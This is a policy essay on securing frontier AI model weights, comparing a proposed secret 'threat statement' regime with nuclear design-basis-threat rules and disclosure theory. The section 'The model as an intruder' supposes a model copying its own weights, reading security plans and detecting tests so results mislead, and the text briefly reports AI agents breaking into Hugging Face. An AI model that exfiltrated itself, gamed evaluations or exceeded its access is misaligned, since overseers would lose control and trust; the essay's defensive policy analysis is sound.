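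The European Union gives its regulator more access. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign must name the kinds of attacker their security should stop, including insiders. They give the European Commission's AI Office their full framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries if needed to assess or reduce the risks. The summaries can leave out details that would weaken the companies' defences or reveal commercial secrets.

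This is the closest existing parallel to the nuclear arrangement, because officials can read what the public cannot. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026, including by demanding documents and imposing fines. But each company still defines its own attackers, whereas a nuclear regulator sets the DBT. Officials can compare the companies' choices and challenge weak ones, so the AI Office may develop a common standard through its decisions. If it does so in confidential correspondence, outsiders will struggle to find out what the standard is.

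### Who has the threat information

In December 2025 the US Congress took a step toward an official threat statement for AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), available in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, must identify the weaknesses of advanced AI technology and the parts of its supply chain that would help an adversary most.

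The NSA may work with companies that volunteer. The law lets the director decide which agencies, researchers and companies should receive the guidance, share it "at unclassified or classified levels", and choose how to divide it between the two. The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, a related bill reproduced in AGORA, would create a playbook with general advice in an unclassified part and would allow intelligence assessments in a classified annex.

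Even a detailed classified version would not be a DBT, because the law does not require developers to defeat the attackers described in that version. It would be more like the threat assessment that comes before a DBT. The NSA could already have given some developers classified guidance without the public knowing, and the law does not require it to announce this.

In June 2026 the US president also ordered a classified process to measure how good AI models are at hacking, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). Models that reach a classified threshold become "covered frontier models", a term the order does not define publicly, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such models for 30 days before release. The law firm summary *New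 AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* quotes the order's conditions, which include confidentiality and protection against insiders.

The order does not tell developers who might try to steal those models or how strong an attack to expect. In the United States, intelligence agencies and the companies' security teams each hold part of that information: the agencies know more about foreign attackers, and the security teams know their own systems. Each developer writes its own threat model and mostly keeps it private. Two developers could both promise to stop criminal groups but make very different assumptions about those groups' size, money and inside help.

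## Late 2026: what a two-part rule for AI security would contain and cost

Under a rule like the nuclear one, the government would replace AI developers' separate threat models with a single description of the attacker, publish an outline of it and keep the rest secret. No government has adopted such a rule for AI, so the example below is an illustration with made-up numbers. It covers one requirement, protecting model weights from theft, and assumes that Congress has created the institute in the Department of Commerce that RAND researchers suggested in 2025.

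### A rule against stealing model weights

The published duty could be a single sentence requiring developers to prevent the attackers described in the current threat statement from copying the weights of their most capable models, including checkpoints saved during training, and to detect any attempt. The institute would also publish some minimum measures, such as requiring two people to approve any bulk copy of the weights and limiting how fast data can leave the network that holds them.

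The speed limit would work like the stand-off distance for vehicle bombs at a nuclear plant. The rule would require a limit low enough that an attacker couldn't copy the weights before the developer was likely to notice, but it wouldn't give a figure. If the secret threat statement assumed that an attacker could stay hidden for 30 days, a one-terabyte model would need a limit of about three megabits per second. For 90 days, the limit would be about one megabit per second. An attacker who knew the required speed could work out the assumed time and plan to stay hidden for longer.

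The institute would also publish its method for choosing the attackers, including which agencies it consults, which traits it considers, and how often it reviews them. It would explain how it decides what to expect of a private company and whether cost counts, which the NRC's commissioners had not agreed on when they strengthened the DBT in 2003. The IAEA's model DBT, a form with blanks, could serve as a template.

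Officials from the institute, the NSA and the FBI would fill in the form in secret. They might assume forty skilled hackers working for a year, two unpublished software flaws, and one recruited employee with access to the training computers but not the weights. They would record what they left out and whether they did so because of weak evidence or cost. The intelligence behind these choices would go into a classified annex. The rest would fall into a category like Safeguards Information, so engineers could read it after a background check, without a security clearance.

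Each developer would then write a security plan showing how it would stop those attackers, and the institute would approve it or send it back. The plan would cover who can access the weights, where copies are stored, what triggers the alarms and how staff would respond.

To test the plan, a team working for the institute would try to steal a decoy file the same size as the weights. The team would start with the recruited employee's access and the resources in the threat statement. It would record how much of the file got out before staff noticed and stopped the theft. The institute would choose the scenario and the date.

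Each year the institute would publish the number of tests and failures, the broad areas where it found problems, and whether developers had corrected them. It would also announce any change to the threat statement and say whether the assumed attacker had become stronger or weaker. The NRC did not disclose this when it revised its restricted guide in 2022, although an attacker would gain very little from knowing it.

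| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty and minimum measures | Congress and the institute, after public comment | Everyone |
| Method for choosing attackers | The institute, after public comment | Everyone |
| Threat statement | The institute and the intelligence and law enforcement agencies | Developers' authorised security staff, auditors, congressional committees |
| Security plan | The developer | The institute and auditors |
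| Full test results | The institute's test team | The developer, the institute, auditors, congressional committees |
| Annual summary | The institute | Everyone |

### What the institute could release

In 2008, NRC staff proposed releasing security information about a plant only if it revealed no vulnerability there or at any other plant, could not help an attacker, and concerned a problem the plant had corrected or compensated for. The table applies those conditions to four things the institute might want to publish.

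| Item | Reveals a vulnerability? | Could help an attacker? | Corrected? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A corrected flaw | Yes, if other developers still have it | Yes, until they fix it | Yes | Release once the others have fixed it |
| An uncorrected flaw | Yes | Yes | No | Withhold |
| A test pass rate | Not by itself | A little, if there are few developers | Yes, once developers fix what failed | Release, perhaps combining several years |
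| A warning about a named attacker | Not usually | It may alert the attacker | Does not apply | The conditions don't settle it |

Suppose the test team found that an engineer could copy the weights through the backup system, and the developer closed that route. The institute could safely describe the mistake in public if the developer had written the backup software itself, but if three other developers used the same software, attackers could use the description to target them. The NRC generally withheld corrected weaknesses for the same reason. But the institute would have every developer's plan, so it could identify and warn the others using the software. A supplier can also send a software fix to all its customers within days, whereas a plant may need months to move a fence.

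An uncorrected flaw fails all three conditions. A temporary measure could satisfy the third, but the 2012 Y-12 break-in showed how long such measures can stay in place while nobody repairs the equipment, so the institute would need to set a deadline for the permanent repair.

Publishing a pass rate may be riskier for AI than for nuclear power. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2008) argued that yearly totals for the whole nuclear industry would not help an attacker, because plants have already corrected the weaknesses found and the totals don't show which plant had which problem. The second reason is weaker for AI because there are so few developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected frontier AI rules to concern only five to ten very large companies. If the institute tested six developers and reported one failure, an attacker would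 have only six candidates, and employees or journalists might soon identify the one that failed.

Combining three years of results would better hide the developer's identity, but a decline in security would take longer to show up. The public would lose less from the withholding of names than it does in the nuclear case. POGO complained in 2008 that residents of Westchester County, New York, worried about the nearby Indian Point plant, could learn nothing about it from a report that named no plants. A stolen AI model could harm people anywhere, whichever developer lost it, so the record of the whole industry is closer to what most people need to know.

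The American government has already published a warning about a named group of attackers. In September 2026, the NSA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the government's cybersecurity agency accused AI companies based in China of systematic "distillation", according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). Distillation means collecting a model's answers and using them to train another model. It can capture some of the value of the original model's weights without anyone stealing them.

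The warning could reach every developer, including those without cleared staff, and the companies in China already knew about their own activities. The NRC's conditions deal with weaknesses in the defences, so they would not have helped officials decide whether to issue the warning. The main danger in naming an attacker is revealing how the government found out, so the institute would need a separate condition to protect intelligence sources.

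### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

People usually argue for borrowing from nuclear regulation because of the scale of the possible harm. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research because the worst events in each could kill thousands of people within months. He accepts that the AI systems of early 2025 did not appear to pose such a threat. Comparable harm would be a good reason to regulate AI security, but whether the same split between public rules and secret threat details would work depends on who the attackers are and how they operate.

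The most awkward difference is that American nuclear licensees have been exempt since 1967 from defending against enemies of the United States, whereas RAND designed SL4 and SL5 to stop state hackers. If the institute copied the nuclear exemption, its threat statement would leave out the attackers with the most to gain from stealing the weights. If it included them, it would be asking private companies to keep out foreign intelligence services, and RAND had concluded that no developer could yet keep out the strongest ones.

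The government would therefore have to help. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company met even SL3, and that companies might in time need support from their country's intelligence and security agencies, especially at SL4 and SL5. OpenAI and Anthropic have since hired people from American intelligence to counter state espionage, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). Former officers know how spies work, but they do not automatically keep their access to current intelligence. *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights. Companies could then volunteer for the NSA's help in detecting and analysing threats.

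The institute's rule could require developers to stop attackers up to a certain strength and to delay stronger ones until the government responds. POGO objected that help would arrive too late under the nuclear version of this rule. That objection is stronger for AI because nobody can undo the theft.

Officials could also struggle to tell whether an attacker was working for a state. On October 13, 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reported that he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI venture. NDTV Profit's *Sex, Bribes And Spies* noted that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, and that his lawyer called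 the allegations "wholly out of character".

Whatever the court decides, a security team that catches a spying employee may not know for months whether he was working for a rival company, a foreign government or himself. A threat statement should therefore describe what attackers can do and leave out who employs them. The NRC moved in this direction when it clarified the 1967 exemption in 2007.

AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. The NRC took more than six years to turn its 2015 draft guide into the 2022 revision. Rosen and Covino estimate that the performance of AI models doubles every four months and that Chinese developers are seven to eight months behind American ones. If the first estimate is right, performance would double three times between yearly threat reviews, and attackers, like defenders, can use AI.

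The two-part structure helps here because officials could update a restricted threat statement in weeks without amending the published rule. But developers can't rebuild a data centre in weeks, so the institute would have to base requirements for buildings and hardware on the attackers it expected several years ahead, and limit frequent changes to things like software and monitoring.

Few AI staff hold clearances, so most could not read classified intelligence even if agencies offered it. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, warns that knowledge of how hostile groups try to obtain and use dangerous AI capabilities will remain behind "highly classified walls". A category like Safeguards Information would help only with the intelligence that officials were willing to move into it.

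#### Commercial secrets

Developers also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. According to Cybersecurity Wiki, the law professor Peter Swire's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes between withholding information because attackers could use it and withholding it because competitors could. An outsider who sees a blacked-out page can't tell which motive applied.

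The Indian Express reported, citing five people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI staff had warned managers and the board about lax security since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could also see the technical details of many of its projects. OpenAI replied that it invested heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its programme was working. In August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of the five people.

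OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning to sell shares to the public. Evidence of weak security could lower their share price, so a company might call that evidence sensitive just to protect the price. California's law allows redactions for both commercial and security reasons. The institute could be stricter and remove a passage for security only if its own staff agreed that the passage would help an attacker.

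#### The model as an intruder

The nuclear DBT describes human adversaries, while an AI developer may also have to guard against its own model. A model that helps staff with their work is already inside the network, and it could read the threat statement or the security plan if someone saved them on a computer it could reach. The institute's rules would have to keep both documents off open networks and away from the company's own models, and staff could not use those models to draft or check the plan. That would be a nuisance for companies that use AI for much of their daily work.

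Tests would also be less reliable. The institute could check whether a model would try to copy its own weights out of the company, but Rosen and Covino warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A good result might show only that the model had detected the test. Nuclear exercises had a similar problem when guards knew how many attackers to expect.

### When secrecy protects the weights, and when it doesn't

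People who find a security flaw in software commonly report it privately to the supplier, and the details become public once the supplier has fixed it. Publication gives users a reason to install the fix, teaches other programmers to avoid the mistake and puts pressure on suppliers to write better software. But military and intelligence organisations tend to keep a weakness secret even after fixing it.

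In his 2004 paper, Swire tried to explain how both habits could make sense. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he asked how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. He named the four possible combinations after the settings where they are typical. The AI examples in this table are illustrations, not Swire's own.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
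|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: what one developer's alarms look for | Information sharing: an unfixed flaw in software that several developers use |
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: facts that everyone already knows | Open source: a general design for isolating weights |

Swire argues that a hidden defence works best the first time someone attacks it, and that attackers who can probe it easily and repeatedly will eventually learn what the defender is hiding. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a blog post about a draft of Swire's paper, highlights the variable L, how much an attacker learns from each attack. For an armed attack on a nuclear plant, L is small because the attackers will probably be killed or arrested. But hackers can send an AI company's staff a thousand deceptive emails and learn from every one that fails.

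Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity argued to Swire on a public mailing list that the same is true of any program, since an attacker can run it as often as necessary. Swire replied that an attacker can't do this when the program is on someone else's system and they have no continuous access to it (Aitel 2004, *Security & Obscurity*). Both points apply to a frontier developer. Anyone can question its public model as often as they like, but a hacker can't repeatedly probe a network with no outside connection. So secrecy should protect the innermost defences for much longer than the outer ones.

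Another of Aitel's objections suggests that it is hard to measure whether secrecy works. Aitel (2004) pointed out that people know when someone has stolen their chair but may not know when someone has hacked them. A developer that kept its defences secret and saw no thefts could easily believe the secrecy had worked, even if a thief had already copied the weights.

The strongest argument for secrecy in AI is that a thief may need to succeed only once. This is a good reason to hide the details of one developer's alarms, and Swire also thought secrecy helped defenders a great deal in surveillance. It is a weaker reason to hide the general design of the defences, because a mistake in a design that every developer uses could expose them all, and outside experts might find it if the design were public.

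Swire concluded that disclosure does more good when there are many separate defenders, no way to inform them without also informing attackers, and no authority that can make them act. Frontier developers meet only some of these conditions. They are few enough to be warned privately and quickly, but they use software and equipment that many other organisations also use, and no American regulator can yet order them to fix a flaw. Private warnings can also be ignored, as when TEPCO's managers failed to act on lessons they had heard in confidence. Private sharing would work better under the hypothetical rule because the institute could refuse to approve a developer's plan.

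Secrecy would mainly limit outside scrutiny of the threat statement. Researchers could still criticise the duty, the method and the general designs, as they already do with the draft standard for SL5. They couldn't argue that forty hackers was too few, or that the institute had dropped some capability because developers found it too expensive to stop. The nuclear record suggests that outsiders would most want to examine the threat statement.

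Editing reports for publication would cost little by comparison. In 2006 the NRC's staff expected to issue about 160 security inspection reports a year and estimated that publishing edited versions would take six more employees, or roughly one for every 27 reports. In 2008 the estimate for the editing alone was about half that. At either rate, an institute that inspected ten developers twice a year would need less than one person. But the NRC's objection that the edited reports would contain little of value would still apply.

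### Sharing threats with developers

Some sharing already happens in private. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had criticised the administration's approach as ad hoc.

Hersman describes what can go wrong without an agreed channel. On June 12, 2026, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 model and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision, which it said was triggered by a narrow way around the safeguards. It restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman argues that the two sides had no shared facts, made up the rules as they went along, and now have little trust in each other. She calls for an AI threat fusion centre to bring government and company information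 together.

In Rosen and Covino's more detailed plan, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence agencies, would collect the classified information, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would handle reports from companies and outside evaluators. The intelligence office would then send warnings to industry at suitable levels of classification. Hersman also lists proposals from two other Washington think tanks for more sharing with developers. They are mostly about people misusing AI models, but the same channel could carry warnings about theft.

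In the nuclear industry, private access to the threat details gave NEI an advantage over citizen groups when it commented on the public rule. AI developers who helped the government understand the threat would gain the same advantage when the rule was written. GAO's recommendation that different officials handle the intelligence and the industry's objections would be easy to follow from the start. The institute could also publish a list of who had seen each draft without helping a thief.

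### Reporting incidents in confidence

Ortega's proposal covers what happens after something goes wrong. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose certain extreme risks. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, which the company would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then investigate the causes, with access to documents and to the model, and require every relevant company to make changes.

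He takes each step from existing practice. Nuclear plants must notify the NRC of an event within one to 24 hours, depending on how serious it is, and must report failures of backup systems even when nobody needed them. The NRC has also changed its rules after accidents. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 led to new fire safety rules in 1980, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the agency stationed inspectors permanently at every plant.

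Ortega wrote his proposal for models already released to the public, but his definition of an incident would also suit the protection of weights. A security plan is also a set of claims, such as "no single employee can copy the weights". If an employee found a way to copy them alone and reported it, that would be an incident under his definition, even if nobody had stolen anything. California's current law would not require a report in that case.

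Ortega acknowledges that, under this definition, a company could reduce its reporting by claiming less. He suggests that the agency might review each case beforehand to make sure it contains the important claims. The institute would have that power anyway, because it would approve the security plans.

A definition can also be too broad. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), a summary of Ortega's proposal by the organisation where he worked on it, warns that a company that counts too many events as incidents will create unnecessary work for its security staff. The officials who receive the reports would also have unnecessary work. The regulators responsible for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and Peach Bottom both had early warnings and did too little to check them. Fast reporting would achieve little unless the institute had enough staff to check what companies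 told it.

An incident can have both confidential and public reports. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and independent organisations published reports on the incident within weeks.

### Four remedies and their nuclear record

#### Cleared auditors

Someone outside the institute could read the secret documents and report publicly on whether officials had followed their own method. GAO's 2006 audit of the DBT is the best evidence that this works, since it led the NRC to change its procedures. But the audit came almost three years after the decision, and only at a congressman's request. AI develops fast enough that the threat statement could change several times in that period. Auditors would need a permanent right of access and a yearly deadline.

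GAO also didn't say whether the attacker described in the secret threat details was strong enough. Technical experts might be more willing to judge that. Rosen and Covino propose a reserve of cleared experts for AI emergencies, who could perhaps do this work between crises. Rosen and Covino also want a federal scheme to accredit outside auditors of developers. If developers choose and pay those auditors, as TEPCO did with its committee in 2021, the auditors may still find many problems, but the public will have less reason to trust a favourable report.

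#### Paired reports

The NRC's annual reports, one public and one for Congress only, let legislators ask informed questions in private. But readers of the public report can't tell whether it fairly represents the other one.

The Union of Concerned Scientists suggested that a cleared panel compare the two versions. Such a panel would be more useful for AI than it would have been for nuclear plants. Because there are so few AI developers, the institute would have to remove more from the public version to avoid identifying them, and readers would have to rely more on someone else's assurance that it was fair.

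#### Delayed release

The NRC's third release condition, that a problem must be fixed first, is close to what software engineers do, except that it sets no deadline. Under the staff's 2006 plan, a slow repair would also have delayed the embarrassment of disclosure. For AI, the institute could promise to publish a general description of every serious flaw within, say, six months of finding it, unless a senior official gave a signed reason for waiting.

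TEPCO's published comparison of repair times shows that such a description can be useful without helping an intruder. An AI developer could similarly disclose how long it took to withdraw access from departing employees, compared with the average.

#### Published criteria

Publishing the tests that officials apply in secret is the cheapest remedy, but it has the poorest record, mainly because the NRC seldom did it properly. GAO's recommendation on criteria for the DBT had little effect, and in 2004 the commissioners replaced a strict test for withholding information with a looser one.

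The NRC Office of the Inspector General found another gap when it audited how the agency decides which of its commissioners' decision papers to release. The commissioners had used such papers to approve a new policy without telling the public or asking for comments, although the inspector general thought it would have been appropriate to inform people. Criteria for AI would therefore need some protection against unannounced changes. The law could require the institute to publish any change before it took effect.
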